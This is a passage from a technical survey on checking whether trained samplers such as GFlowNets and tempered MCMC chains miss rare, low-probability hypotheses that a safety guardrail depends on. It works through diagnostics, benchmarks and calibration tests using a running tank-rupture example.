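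Chen, Drapeau and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Exploration-Exploitation in GFlowNets via Markov Chain Perspectives*, change the balance condition itself. Their α-GFN objectives give the forward policy weight α and the backward policy weight 1 − α at every step. For a path of T steps, trajectory balance becomes:

$$\alpha^{T} Z\,P_F(\tau)=(1-\alpha)^{T} R(x)\,P_B(\tau\mid x)$$

The factors cancel at α = 0.5, leaving the ordinary condition. A smaller α keeps the network's choices more varied, and a larger one concentrates them sooner on actions that have led to high rewards. If α is not 0.5, the trained network may not sample in proportion to the reward. Chen and colleagues therefore hold α at another value for the first part of training, then gradually move it to 0.5.

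With this schedule, networks found more modes in 21 of 25 settings on a task with bit strings. In the hardest version of a task that builds sets of items, the average number of modes found with trajectory balance rose from 0 to 592. On molecules, the number rose only from 38 to 40. The networks sometimes fitted the rewards less well, even though α had returned to 0.5. In one test with medium-sized sets, the rank correlation between probability and reward fell from 0.97 to 0.78.

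These gains are less relevant to a guardrail than they appear. Chen and colleagues count a mode only if its reward exceeds a threshold, but K has only 1/99 of the rival's reward. On molecules, most of the improvement came from values of α above 0.5, which Chen and colleagues say quickly suppress low-reward and unseen actions. With trajectory balance, training at α = 0.1 found about half as many modes as the standard objective. A setting that finds more of the best molecules could therefore make it harder to find an improbable hypothesis that predicts disaster.

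### Choosing a remedy

The appropriate remedy depends on how training fails.

| What the engineer observes | What to try |
|---|---|
| New modes keep appearing late in the run | Longer training |
| The network finds a hypothesis and later loses it | A replay buffer that retains it |
| A hypothesis known to be missing is one or two changes from a common one | Noise or local search |
| The missing hypotheses probably share parts with known ones | A loss-guided helper |
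| The helper keeps returning to hypotheses that the main network handles well | ACE, with a minimum weight for the explorer's paths |
| Separate runs find different modes | Pooling their draws and scoring each hypothesis by its reward |
| Separate runs all find the same modes | HCG or MoGX, and a different training loss |
| High-reward hypotheses are missing | An α-GFN schedule that ends at 0.5 |

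An isolated hypothesis that every run misses produces none of these signs unless someone already suspects it exists. If a domain expert or a different search method proposes the hypothesis, the engineer can compute its reward, add it to the replay buffer and use the backward policy to create training paths that end there. If a network draws K once in a million attempts, making one training path in a hundred end at K would raise K's average contribution to the loss from less than 0.0001 to 0.85.

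## Checking a trained sampler when the true posterior is unknown

An engineer can often show with little compute that a trained sampler has missed a mode, but generally cannot show that it has found them all. The usual scores depend on the sampler's own draws, so they can look perfect even when the sampler misses most of the posterior. A separate search for modes detects large gaps much better, but the best-tested version needs continuous parameters and would have trouble detecting a hypothesis with one percent of the posterior probability. For discrete hypotheses such as causal graphs, the engineer has to combine several weaker checks, which give a guarantee only under extra assumptions about the posterior.

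### Scores computed from the sampler's own draws

Most of these scores use importance weights. The weight of a draw h is its reward divided by the sampler's probability of producing it, w = R(h)/q(h). An exact sampler draws every hypothesis in proportion to its reward, so all its weights are equal. The effective sample size (ESS) measures how close a batch of n draws comes to this:

$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{n\sum_i w_i^2}$$

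It ranges from 1/n, when one draw carries all the weight, to 1, when the weights are equal.

In the tank example, a sampler that has dropped K draws only the rival. Every weight is 99, so the ESS is 1, the same as for a correct sampler. Xu proves that the ESS is 1 whenever a sampler reproduces part of the target exactly and draws nothing outside it, however small that part is. In a test with eight separate clusters in 16 dimensions, a sampler that reproduced one cluster had an ESS of about 0.99 while missing 87 percent of the probability. Trained samplers that covered two clusters had ESS values between 0.91 and 0.97. Small errors within the covered part hardly lower the ESS. If the logarithm of the sampler's probability is off by at most δ there, the ESS is at least $e^{-4\delta}$, or 0.96 for δ = 0.01, regardless of how much is missing elsewhere.

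The ESS falls when a batch happens to include a badly understated hypothesis. Suppose the sampler draws K once in 10,000 attempts instead of once in 100. A single draw of K then has about 100 times the weight of any other draw, and lowers the ESS of a batch of 1,000 draws to about 0.11. But about 90 percent of such batches contain no K and have an ESS of 1. If the ESS drops, the engineer should examine the draw with the largest weight before dismissing it as an outlier.

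Another common score is the evidence lower bound (ELBO), the average of ln w over the sampler's draws. Reverse KL training minimises the negative of the ELBO, so anyone who doesn't know Z can't use it to detect the loss of K either.

### Lost modes and wrong proportions

Xu divides the missing mass into two parts:

$$M=\underbrace{\sum_{j:\,q_j=0}p_j}_{\text{lost modes}}+\underbrace{\sum_{j:\,q_j>0}\max(p_j-q_j,\,0)}_{\text{wrong proportions}}$$

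The first sum covers modes that the sampler never visits, and the second covers modes that it visits too rarely. In practice, the boundary between them depends on the number of draws. With 40,000 draws, a mode that the sampler visits on average once in 100,000 draws will usually look like one that it never visits.

An engineer who has an independent estimate of Z can compare it with the average importance weight to calculate what share of the posterior a sampler has lost. The average estimates Z if the sampler reaches every mode, even in the wrong proportions. If the sampler has lost some modes, the average estimates only the total reward of those that remain, which is Z times one minus the lost share. The table applies both scores to the tank example, where Z is 100.

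| Sampler | Missing mass | ESS | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 1 | 100 |
| Never draws K | 0.01 | 1 | 99 |
| Draws K and the rival equally often | 0.49 | 0.51 | 100 |

The ESS detects only the wrong proportions, and the average weight detects only the lost mode. Xu's experiments show the same pattern. Three samplers had each lost modes holding 10.4 percent of the probability. The average weight implied a loss of 10.4 percent each time, although the mass in wrong proportions rose from 0 to 5.9 percent. In twelve other samplers that reached every mode, a comparison of normalising constants indicated no loss, even when 64 percent of the mass was in the wrong place.

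Losing a mode is the more serious fault for a guardrail that scores hypotheses by their rewards, so this comparison measures the right quantity. But detecting the loss of K requires an independent estimate of Z that is accurate to within one percent, which is difficult to get. A simple annealing method that Xu tried was wrong by 4.1 nats, a factor of about 60. Such methods tend to underestimate Z when they miss modes themselves. If the estimate in the tank example were 98 instead of 100, the sampler's calculated loss would be negative.

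### Searching for the modes separately

Xu proposes searching the target distribution directly for modes, then testing whether the sampler visits them. This can take much less compute than training a better sampler, because one point near each missing mode is enough to reveal it.

The search starts from many widely scattered points and climbs from each towards higher reward. It follows the gradient at first, then switches to a Newton-type method that also uses second derivatives. The second stage is essential because gradient climbing alone performed poorly on a target with stretched modes. Runs that belonged to the same mode ended about 18 units apart, and many runs stopped at saddle points, which are flat spots that are not peaks.

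The check then estimates how much probability each mode holds. Height alone is not enough, since a broad mode holds more probability than a narrow one of the same height. The Laplace approximation fits a bell curve to the peak $x_j$ and calculates the mass under it:

$$\ln m_j=\ln R(x_j)+\frac d2\ln 2\pi-\frac12\ln\det A_j$$

Here d is the number of dimensions, and the matrix $A_j$ describes how sharply ln R curves downwards at the peak. Dividing each mode's mass by the total gives that mode's estimated share of the posterior, $\hat p_j$.

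Finally, the check assigns each draw in a large batch from the sampler to its nearest mode, measuring distance relative to each mode's width. This gives the sampler's share for each mode, $\hat q_j$, and the estimated missing mass is the sum of $\max(\hat p_j-\hat q_j,0)$. The check requires no draws from the posterior, and it works even when q(h) can't be calculated. One such sampler, a diffusion-type model, had reached one of 32 modes and was missing 57 percent of the mass. The check estimated this to within 0.3 percentage points, using about half a percent of the compute used for training.

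The bell-curve approximation is often crude, but relative errors common to all modes cancel when each mass is divided by the total. If the remaining relative error in each mode's mass is at most η in either direction, the estimate of missing mass is off by at most 2η/(1 − η). Modes with similar shapes have similar errors, which explains the good results on targets with such modes. The bound is less useful for a small mode. At η = 0.01 it allows an error of about 0.02, twice K's mass of 0.01.

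An incomplete search can lower or raise the estimate. If there are two equal modes and both the sampler and the search miss the same one, the estimate is zero instead of 0.5. In another example, the search misses a mode that the sampler visits, so draws from that mode count towards a neighbouring mode and the estimate rises from 0.2 to 0.37.

A self-diagnostic compares the full set of R restarts with a search a quarter as large. A result passes if the full set finds less than 10 percent more total mass and less than 10 percent more modes, and if modes that only one restart reached hold less than 5 percent of the mass. Over 60 test configurations, 16 results passed, of which 15 were accurate to within 0.01. Xu did not calibrate these thresholds on separate targets and describes them as heuristic.

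### Accuracy and cost

Xu compared the check with annealed sequential Monte Carlo (SMC), which moves a population of samples through a series of distributions from an easy one to the target, reweighting and resampling along the way. SMC supplied the independent estimate of Z. The Many-Well target has 32 modes in 16 dimensions, and its rotated version also stretches the modes. Compute figures are percentages of the sampler's training budget, and errors are averages over five runs.

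| Target | Error of check | Error of best SMC | Cost of check | Cost of best SMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight Gaussian clusters | 0.0183 | 0.0154 | 2.7% | 70.5% |
| The same, with more restarts | 0.0001 | 0.0154 | 10.4% | 70.5% |
| Many-Well | 0.0014 | 0.0080 | 2.7% | 281.7% |
| Rotated Many-Well | 0.0008 | 0.1108 | 2.7% | 281.7% |

Parallel tempering, which links chains run on flattened versions of the target, is a stronger competitor. It estimates each mode's share directly and can detect both kinds of missing mass. In a separate Many-Well test, its estimate matched the true missing mass to four decimal places, but it required almost 16 times as much computation as the check, whose error was 0.0001.

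The check's speed advantage shrinks in higher dimensions because the second derivatives take longer to compute. At 128 dimensions the check took 18.7 percent of the training time, and Xu estimates that at about 700 dimensions it would take as long as training.

### Would the check find K?

If K were a mode with continuous parameters, detecting it would depend on whether the search reached it and whether the engineer looked beyond the estimated total missing mass. That total is unreliable for such a small mode, because the formula keeps positive differences and discards negative ones, so random errors in the shares do not cancel. When the eight-cluster sampler was missing nothing, the estimate was still 0.098 with 256 restarts and 0.006 with 1,024. In the test closest to K, a Many-Well sampler had lost modes holding 0.8 percent of the mass. The estimate was 0.012, compared with 0.007 when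 nothing was missing.

The self-diagnostic's thresholds are also too loose for K. If a search that had found 32 modes found K only in its last restarts, the total mass would grow by about 1 percent and the number of modes by 3 percent. K would hold 1 percent of the mass, well below the 5 percent limit. The diagnostic would pass this search even though it had just found a new catastrophic hypothesis.

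The list of modes is more useful than these totals. An exact sampler should produce K about 400 times in 40,000 draws, so once K was on the list, a count of zero would clearly show that the sampler was missing it. The engineer could then compute K's predicted harm and add K to the guardrail's hypotheses without retraining the sampler.

None of this helps if the search never reaches K. If a single restart reaches K with probability a, then R restarts all miss it with probability $(1-a)^R$. With 1,024 restarts, that is 37 percent for a = 1/1,024 and 90 percent for a = 0.0001. The smaller search in the self-diagnostic would also miss K, so neither the estimate nor the diagnostic would reveal the error. In one run with eight clusters, the search missed even larger modes. It found the same four at both budgets, and the estimate was off by 0.29.

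A mode's posterior share is a poor guide to how easily a search will find it. Xu studied a cluster of 13 atoms with about 1,500 stable arrangements. At high temperature, about seven arrangements held 90 percent of the weight found by a search with 6,000 restarts, but the first 500 restarts found only 3 percent of that weight. A search can reach an unimportant mode many times because its basin is broad and still miss an important mode with a narrow basin.

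### What can replace it for graphs

The check does not apply to causal graphs or programs, which are discrete and so have no second derivatives. But discrete hypotheses don't need a Laplace approximation, because the reward of a graph is already its unnormalised posterior probability.

Hill climbing from many random graphs is a simple substitute for the mode search. At each step, the program scores every graph that differs by one arrow and moves to the best, until no change improves the reward. It should record every graph it scores, because a catastrophic hypothesis may not be a peak. K is one arrow away from the rival, which has 99 times its reward, so a climb that reaches K continues to the rival. A list of final peaks would therefore omit K, even though the program had scored it.

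The rewards of the distinct graphs found also add up to a lower bound on Z. In the tank example, the rewards of the rival and K sum to 100, but a sampler that never draws K has an average weight of 99, so it must be missing something. If the difference is larger than the sampling noise, it proves a loss without a separate estimate of Z.

For any graph on the list, the engineer can also calculate how often a GFlowNet would draw it. Da Silva, Alves and colleagues (2025), in *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?*, use the identity

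$$q(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim P_B(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{P_F(\tau)}{P_B(\tau\mid x)}\right]$$

The backward policy takes x apart along a random path τ, and the program divides the path's forward probability by its backward probability. K has two paths, each with backward probability 1/2. If each has forward probability 0.0000005, both ratios are 0.000001, which is the probability that the sampler generates K. An exact sampler would generate K with probability 0.01, so we can detect the error without ever drawing K from the sampler. Graphs with many arrows have too many paths to list, but we can estimate their probability by averaging the ratios over paths drawn from the backward policy.

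Da Silva and colleagues generalize this comparison into a score called flow consistency in subgraphs (FCS). They select small groups of objects, rescale the rewards and the sampler's probabilities so that each sums to one within a group, and average the total variation distance between the two across groups. In tests small enough to compute the true total variation distance, FCS's rank correlation with that distance was 0.99 when the sampled objects were sets and 0.90 when they were sequences, and FCS was up to 1,000 times faster to compute. They also found that popular scores can be misleading, since two GFlowNet variants found more high-reward objects during training than a standard GFlowNet but sampled from the wrong distribution.

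FCS equals zero only for a correct sampler, provided every set could be selected. But if the sets come from the sampler's own draws, K will practically never be in one. Even a set containing just K and the rival gives a distance of only 0.01 when the sampler has dropped K. An engineer worried about rare hypotheses should therefore also report the largest logarithmic error for any single hypothesis. If the sampler gives K a probability of 0.000001, that error is 9.2.

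Comparing independently trained samplers can expand the list. The engineer can pool their draws and calculate the probability of each hypothesis under every sampler. If one sampler draws a hypothesis that another almost never draws, at least one of them is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that the samplers are right, since all three networks in the ring experiment settled on the same ring.

### Tempered chains

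Markov chains provide a check that doesn't depend on a trained network. In *Conditional Diffusion Sampling*, Castro-Macías, Morales-Álvarez and colleagues (2026) call parallel tempering the gold standard for targets with several modes. They ran several samplers on a small molecule with 200,000 evaluations each, and only parallel tempering and their own method, which builds on it, found every mode.

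An ordinary MCMC chain tends to stay in one mode. The time it needs to cross to another typically grows exponentially with the number of dimensions or the distance between modes (Łatuszyński, Moores and Stumpf-Fétizon, 2025, *MCMC Methods for Multi-modal Distributions*). Tempering can remove this obstacle. *Conditions for rapid mixing of parallel and simulated tempering on multimodal distributions* (2009) gives an example with two modes in which an ordinary chain needs exponential time and a tempered one needs only polynomial time.

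However, that speed depends on the modes having similar shapes. *Weight-Preserving Simulated Tempering* (2018) notes that flattening changes the relative weights of modes with different shapes, and the time needed can again grow exponentially. A narrow K and a broad rival differ in this way. Suppose again that the rival is a cluster of 9,900 graphs with reward 0.01 each. Raising all rewards to the power 0.1 lets chains move more freely, but K's share falls from 1 percent to 0.016 percent. The flattened chains then rarely visit K, so they are unlikely to pass it to the chain that samples the real posterior.

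*Modular Markov chain Monte Carlo with application to multimodal sampling* (Park, 2026) avoids this by confining separate chains to separate regions. When a chain proposes a move out of its region, it stays put and records the probability that the move would have been accepted. These probabilities give the relative weights of the regions. An engineer could confine one chain to graphs with the arrow pressure → rupture and another to graphs without it. A move from the rival to K would be accepted with probability 1/99, and the reverse move with probability 1. If the chains propose both moves equally often, the recorded probabilities imply that K has 1/99 of the rival's weight, without requiring a rare crossing.

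More generally, an engineer could restrict one chain to hypotheses that predict serious harm, so that it spends all its time where missing a hypothesis would be dangerous. The chain could still get stuck on one harmful hypothesis and miss another, and the engineer has to be able to define the set of harmful hypotheses in advance.

Bhatnagar, Bogdanov and Mossel (2010), in *The Computational Complexity of Estimating Convergence Time*, prove that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient test can reliably distinguish a chain that has run long enough to be close to its target from one that is still far from it. This includes tests that compare several chains, and it holds even if the engineer knows an upper bound on the time required. The result concerns the worst case, so a diagnostic may still work well on a particular posterior.

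### Estimating the probability of hypotheses not yet drawn

The Good–Turing estimate uses the hypotheses that appear exactly once in a sample to estimate the total probability of those that have not appeared. If $\Phi_1$ hypotheses appear exactly once in n independent draws, the estimate is:

$$\hat M_0=\frac{\Phi_1}{n}$$

Suppose 1,000 draws contain one hypothesis 900 times, 20 hypotheses four times each, four hypotheses twice each and 12 hypotheses once each. The estimated probability that the next draw will be a new hypothesis is 12/1,000, or 1.2 percent. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh, 2017) gives a formula for the typical error of this estimate, which is about 0.0045 for these counts. The worst-case mean squared error is about 0.62/n for n draws, so guaranteeing a typical error of at most 0.001 would take about 620,000 draws.

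The Good–Turing estimate describes the distribution that produced the draws. If the sampler has dropped K and produces the rival 1,000 times, no hypothesis appears exactly once and the estimate is zero. That is accurate for the sampler but gives no information about the posterior. An engineer can use the estimate to decide whether more draws from the same sampler are likely to reveal anything new, but not to detect mode dropping. It measures missing posterior mass only if the draws come from the posterior, for example from a chain that has converged.

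Very small probabilities are difficult to estimate. If the true value is one in a million, an estimate of zero has a tiny absolute error, but that error may matter to a credible-set rule with a small enough α. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) proves that no estimator can achieve arbitrarily small relative error for every distribution, however many draws it uses. The unavoidable error it establishes is only 0.01 percent, so the proof doesn't rule out useful approximations. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) shows that Good–Turing becomes accurate in relative terms under suitable assumptions about the distribution. It also warns against giving unseen items a probability of zero.

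### Why no finite search can certify full coverage

Xu proves that no check based on a finite number of queries can guarantee that a sampler has missed nothing. Suppose a program evaluates the target and its first two derivatives at N points, then reports how much probability the sampler missed. Then add a narrow peak to the target, far from all N points. If the peak is far enough away, its effect on every queried value is smaller than the computer's precision, so the program takes the same steps and gives the same answer for both targets. Because the new peak can hold almost all the probability, that answer must be badly wrong for at least one of them.

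A program that has scored a billion graphs with ten variables has examined fewer than one in a billion of the possible graphs. Two posteriors can have the same rewards for every graph it has scored, while in one of them an unscored graph has reward 1 and predicts disaster. No search can distinguish the two posteriors without scoring that graph or knowing something about the rewards of unscored graphs.

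A guarantee therefore has to come from extra knowledge. If an engineer can prove that the unexamined hypotheses have a total reward of at most B, and the hypotheses found so far have a total reward of F, the unexamined share of the posterior is at most:

$$\frac{B}{F+B}$$

With F = 99 and B = 0.05, that is about 0.05 percent. For continuous targets, if we knew how narrow a peak could be, a fine enough grid would find every peak, but the number of grid points grows exponentially with the dimension. If we could prove a minimum chance of reaching each mode, we could calculate how many restarts are enough. If we could prove an upper limit on a chain's convergence time, we could trust its draws after running it that long.

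Causal graphs offer a more practical possibility, because common scoring functions add up a separate score for each variable and its direct causes. *Learning All Credible Bayesian Network Structures for Model Averaging* (Liao, Sharma and colleagues, 2020) uses this to list every graph whose score is within a chosen margin of the best. Each score is a penalty for poor fit plus a penalty for complexity, so lower is better. The fit penalty cannot fall below zero. If the complexity penalty for a set of causes alone exceeds the score of a simpler subset by more than the margin, the program can therefore discard that set and every larger set containing it without scoring them.

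For example, with 1,000 observations, each parameter adds about 3.45 points to the penalty. Suppose a yes-or-no variable has a score of 40 with its current causes, and the permitted margin is 5. If we add causes until it has four, all yes-or-no, it needs 16 parameters, and even a perfect fit would score about 55, which is above the limit of 45.

The margin corresponds to a Bayes factor, which is how many times better the best graph explains the data. If K and its rival have equal priors, the rival explains the data 99 times better than K, so a complete list would include K with a limit of 150 but not with a limit of 20. With a high enough limit, such a list can also include the hypotheses required for the guardrail's rules. Every member of the credible set has at least α times the posterior of the most probable hypothesis, so a limit of 1/α is enough to include the whole set. This limit is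 200 for α = 0.005 and 20,000 for α = 0.00005. For the cautious-hypothesis rule, it is enough to set the limit to 1 divided by the harm that the most probable hypothesis predicts, which gives 10,000 in the tank example.

Liao and colleagues tested limits of up to 150 on 26 datasets with up to 57 variables. At 150, they obtained complete lists for ten datasets, including one with 48 variables that took 1.3 seconds to search. Another 14 reached a cap of 150,000 graphs, and two ran out of time. The program doesn't collect graphs in order of score, so a list that reaches the cap could omit K. Even a complete list is not enough for the average-harm rule, because a huge number of improbable graphs outside it could together hold a large share of the posterior.

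## Testing a sampler on problems with a known answer

When a problem's posterior is known, an engineer can measure exactly how much too rarely a sampler draws each hypothesis. A failure is good evidence against the training method, but a pass does not guarantee that the method will work on the guardrail's real problem. Most published tests average over arrows, over modes of equal weight, or over typical datasets, so their scores would hardly change if the sampler missed a hypothesis with one percent of the posterior. A better test would place the harm in a low-probability mode and measure how much the sampler underestimates that mode's probability.

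### Enumerating every graph

There are 29,281 possible causal graphs with five labelled variables, few enough for a computer to score them all. Deleu and colleagues generated 100 observations from a random graph, computed the reward of every possible graph, and divided each reward by the total to get the exact posterior. They repeated this with 20 different true graphs.

They then compared the sampler with the posterior on three kinds of features, such as whether an arrow leads from one variable to another, and found strong correlations. *A theory of continuous generative flow networks* (2023) and *Joint Bayesian Inference of Graphical Structure and Parameters* (2023) also compared arrow probabilities. In the second paper, the GFlowNet had a typical error of 0.018 and a correlation of 0.998, while the other methods' errors ranged from 0.215 to 0.357.

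Never drawing K would barely affect such figures. The tank example has three variables and so six possible arrows. A sampler that never draws K gives pressure → rupture a probability of 0 instead of 0.01 and gets the other five arrows right. Its typical error is 0.004 and its correlation is 0.99995, both better than the GFlowNet's.

Comparing individual graphs takes little extra work. The network builds each graph by adding one arrow at a time, so a program can start from the empty graph, work up to graphs with more arrows, and calculate the sampler's probability for all 29,281 graphs in one pass. The engineer can then list the graphs that predict serious harm and check each one.

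A divergence measured over whole graphs can also bound how much of the posterior a sampler has dropped. If the dropped hypotheses have total posterior ε, the sampler's Jensen–Shannon divergence from the posterior is at least 0.346ε nats. Whitammer and colleagues' off-policy sampler had a divergence of 0.0005 on graphs of this kind. A run with that divergence cannot have dropped more than about 0.14 percent of the posterior, which rules out dropping a hypothesis as probable as K.

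However, five variables may be too easy a test. With five to eight variables, Malek and colleagues found that none of three training methods was consistently best. Nikzad, Zhilkin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Bayesian DAG Sampling*, tested larger graphs with an algorithm that can compute exact arrow probabilities for up to about 20 variables without listing every graph. They scored each sampler by its largest error on any arrow, so good results on other arrows could not offset a bad one.

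With its default settings, the GFlowNet of Deleu and colleagues gave good estimates in its best runs with eight variables but not with 11, and it froze with 17 or more. A new Markov chain sampler, Gibby, came close to the best accuracy possible for its number of draws. Each generated dataset had 1,000 observations instead of 100, which may have made the task harder. In *Joint Bayesian Inference of Graphical Structure and Parameters*, the GFlowNet's probabilities also matched the rewards less closely with 4,200 protein measurements than with 100. Engineers should therefore test with about as much data as the guardrail will use.

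### Scores that use true samples

If the engineer can draw from the target, scores can average over the target's draws instead of the sampler's. This is possible for an enumerated posterior and for artificial targets, such as a mixture of bell curves at chosen positions. Blessing, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond ELBOs*, describe several such scores. The evidence upper bound (EUBO) averages the logarithm of the importance weight R/q over true samples:

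$$\mathrm{EUBO}=\sum_h p_h\ln\frac{R_h}{q_h}=\ln Z+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

It equals ln Z for a perfect sampler and is higher for any other. The forward effective sample size is

$$\mathrm{ESS}_{\text{forward}}=\left(\sum_h \frac{p_h^2}{q_h}\right)^{-1}$$

and ranges from 0 to 1. The ordinary ESS estimates the same quantity from the sampler's own draws.

Entropic mode coverage measures how evenly the sampler's draws are spread over M known modes:

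$$\mathrm{EMC}=-\sum_{j=1}^{M} q_j\log_M q_j$$

It is 0 if all draws fall in one mode and 1 if the draws are split equally among the modes. The table gives these scores and the total variation distance for the tank example, where ln Z is 4.605.

| Sampler | EUBO | Forward ESS | Entropic mode coverage | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4.605 | 1 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Draws K once in a million | 4.687 | 0.01 | 0.00002 | 0.01 |
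| Draws K and the rival equally often | 5.242 | 0.51 | 1 | 0.49 |

Forward ESS is the most sensitive to the loss of K. Entropic mode coverage is best for a sampler that draws K 50 times too often, because the score is highest when all modes have equal shares. Blessing and colleagues discuss a separate criterion for modes with unequal weights.

Forward scores can still miss a rare mode if the true samples do not include it. Blessing and colleagues computed each score from 2,000 samples. In the tank example, about 20 of those would be K, but a mode with weight 0.0001 would be missing from the samples about 82 percent of the time. When the posterior is enumerated, the engineer can avoid this problem by computing the sums exactly.

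Other scores need only two sets of samples, one from the sampler and one from the target. Bischoff, Darcher and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models*, explain the main ones:

- The Wasserstein distance is the least cost of moving one distribution's probability to match the other's. If the cost is the number of arrows changed, losing K gives a distance of 0.01 when K is one arrow from the rival and 0.12 when it is a dozen away.
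- The sliced version projects the samples onto random lines, which makes the calculation fast. In high dimensions, most lines will miss a difference that shows up in only a few directions.
- Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the samples using a similarity function, so the result depends on which function the engineer chooses.
- A classifier two-sample test trains a network to tell the two sets apart. Its accuracy is 0.5 if they are indistinguishable and 1 if they do not overlap.

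A classifier's best possible accuracy is (1 + TV)/2, which is only 0.505 for a sampler that has lost K. Telling this apart from guessing would take about 40,000 test samples. Bischoff and colleagues also show that the classifier test can miss a real difference if it has too few samples or an unsuitable network.

### Which scores reveal collapse

Blessing and colleagues compared 12 samplers on 12 targets, five of which provided true samples. Their clearest example of a misleading score comes from a mixture of 40 equally weighted Gaussians in 50 dimensions. The simplest sampler, a single Gaussian, had an evidence lower bound (ELBO) of −3.69, where a perfect score is 0. We would expect this value, −ln 40, from a sampler that reproduces one of the 40 modes and misses the rest. A diffusion-based sampler that covered the modes far better had an ELBO of −185.

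The scores based on true samples ranked these two samplers correctly. The single Gaussian had an EUBO of 164 and an MMD of 0.209, while the diffusion sampler had an EUBO of 44 and an MMD of 0.043. Lower is better for both metrics. Across the study, MMD and the Wasserstein distance mostly agreed with each other and often matched how the samples looked.

The EUBO was less reliable for comparing different types of sampler. On a target made from images of clothing, the single Gaussian had an EUBO of 939 and an entropic mode coverage of zero. One diffusion sampler had a much worse EUBO of 3,925 but a coverage of 0.62. For samplers that work in many steps, Blessing and colleagues had to compare whole paths instead of finished samples, which raises the bound. A GFlowNet has the same problem if the engineer uses the probabilities of individual paths, but adding up the probabilities of all paths to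 each object avoids it.

Both versions of ESS tended to be close to either 0 or 1, and forward ESS was mostly zero in high dimensions. This makes forward ESS less useful, because a low value does not distinguish a small loss from a large one. In the tank example, losing one percent of the posterior can already push forward ESS down to 0.01.

Collapse also worsened as the number of dimensions grew. In two dimensions, every sampler except the single Gaussian found all the modes of the mixtures. In 50 and 200 dimensions, only the diffusion-based samplers avoided collapse. Passing a two-dimensional test is therefore weak evidence that a sampler will avoid collapse in a large hypothesis space.

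Later tests have measured losses more directly. Xu calculated the missing probability mass for each mode, and Nikzad and colleagues used a largest-error score, which shows a mistake even if it affects only one arrow. But losing K would change that score by only 0.01, which is less than the random error of 0.016 that an arrow's frequency can have over 1,000 draws.

### Planting a catastrophic hypothesis

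Enumerating every hypothesis gives the full posterior but is feasible only for small problems. In a larger space, an engineer can choose a catastrophic hypothesis, generate data from it, and check whether the trained sampler finds it. The full posterior remains unknown, but the engineer can compute the chosen hypothesis's reward and compare it with that of any other hypothesis.

Deleu and colleagues did something similar with 20 variables. They generated data from random graphs and counted how many arrows differed between the sampler's draws and the true graph. This measures how well the sampler recovers a typical graph, but it would be a poor score when the true graph has a low posterior probability. If that probability is only 0.01, a perfect sampler draws other graphs 99 percent of the time and scores badly. None of the graph-learning experiments described above planted a hypothesis chosen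 for its low posterior.

The amount of data determines how rare the planted hypothesis is. Suppose K needs 20 more bits to describe than its rival, so its odds start at about one to a million, and each observation generated by K adds an average of 0.1 nats to its log odds. After about 93 observations, the odds reach 1 to 99, as in the tank example. After 200, they exceed 400 to 1 in K's favor, and the test is easy. Because individual datasets vary, the engineer should generate many and keep those in which K's reward is close to 1/99 of the rival's.

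The sampler passes if it draws K about 1/99 as often as the rival. The engineer can calculate both probabilities from the network's construction paths, as in the previous section. K must stay out of the replay buffer and the starting points during training. The engineer should also choose the training settings before seeing the results for K, because otherwise the settings may be tuned to that one hypothesis.

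One planted hypothesis shows only whether the sampler can find hypotheses of that kind. A useful set would include one that differs from a common graph by a single arrow, one that differs by a dozen arrows, and one like the two-valve explanation, whose parts improve the fit only in combination.

### Calibration over many datasets

Simulation-based calibration (SBC) tests a sampler on many artificial datasets without needing the exact posterior for any of them. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, describe a version that also works for discrete hypotheses:

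1. Draw a hypothesis from the prior and generate a dataset from it.
2. Run the sampler on the dataset and collect M draws.
3. Choose a quantity, such as predicted harm, and count how many draws have a lower value than the true hypothesis. Break any ties at random.
4. Repeat with new datasets and check whether all ranks from 0 to M occur equally often.

Given the data, the true hypothesis has the same distribution as a draw from the correct posterior, so every rank should be equally common if the sampler is correct. But a sampler that ignores the data and draws from the prior will also pass if the ranked quantity depends only on the hypothesis. Modrák and colleagues detected this fault after a handful of simulations by ranking the likelihood of the data instead. When the sampler ignored just one of 20 observations, however, the likelihood of the full dataset showed only a small discrepancy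 even after 1,000 simulations.

They also prove that the ratio of the exact posterior probability to the sampler's probability is enough by itself to detect any error, given enough simulations. Computing this ratio requires the exact posterior, so an engineer can use it only in tests where directly comparing the two distributions is also possible.

Averaging over datasets can hide a sampler's failure to draw K. Suppose one percent of the datasets come from K and the rest from its rival, and the sampler always draws the rival. When the rival is true, its predicted harm ties with that of every draw, and breaking the ties at random spreads the ranks evenly. When K is true, its predicted harm is higher than that of every draw, so it takes the top rank. The only sign of the fault is a one percent excess at the top rank.

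*Learning the cosmic-ray background of Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes with normalizing flows* (2026) checks ranks with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the observed and expected cumulative frequencies. With 200 datasets, the gap must exceed about 0.096 to be significant at the usual five percent level. Losing K creates a gap of about 0.01, which would need around 18,500 datasets to reach significance on average. *Program Synthesis for Simulation-Based Inference* (2026) used 200 test cases for its calibration check. In a set of that size, K would be true in about two cases on average, and 13 percent of such sets would have no case where K is true.

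### Expected coverage and overconfidence

Another common test uses credible regions, which are sets of the most probable hypotheses that together hold a chosen share of the sampler's probability. Expected coverage is the fraction of simulated datasets for which the region contains the true hypothesis. If 95 percent regions contain the true hypothesis for only 80 percent of the simulated datasets, the sampler is overconfident.

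In the tank example, the rival has a posterior probability of 0.99, so a 95 percent region contains only the rival. K is outside the region whether or not the sampler has dropped it, so coverage is 99 percent in both cases. An engineer would have to test levels above 99 percent to see any difference.

Simulation-based inference uses a simulator's output to approximate the posterior over the simulator's settings. In *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021) measured the coverage of these approximations at levels from 5 to 95 percent on seven scientific and toy problems. Every method they tested was overconfident on at least one problem. Overconfidence was generally worse with few simulations, but even a large number did not guarantee good coverage.

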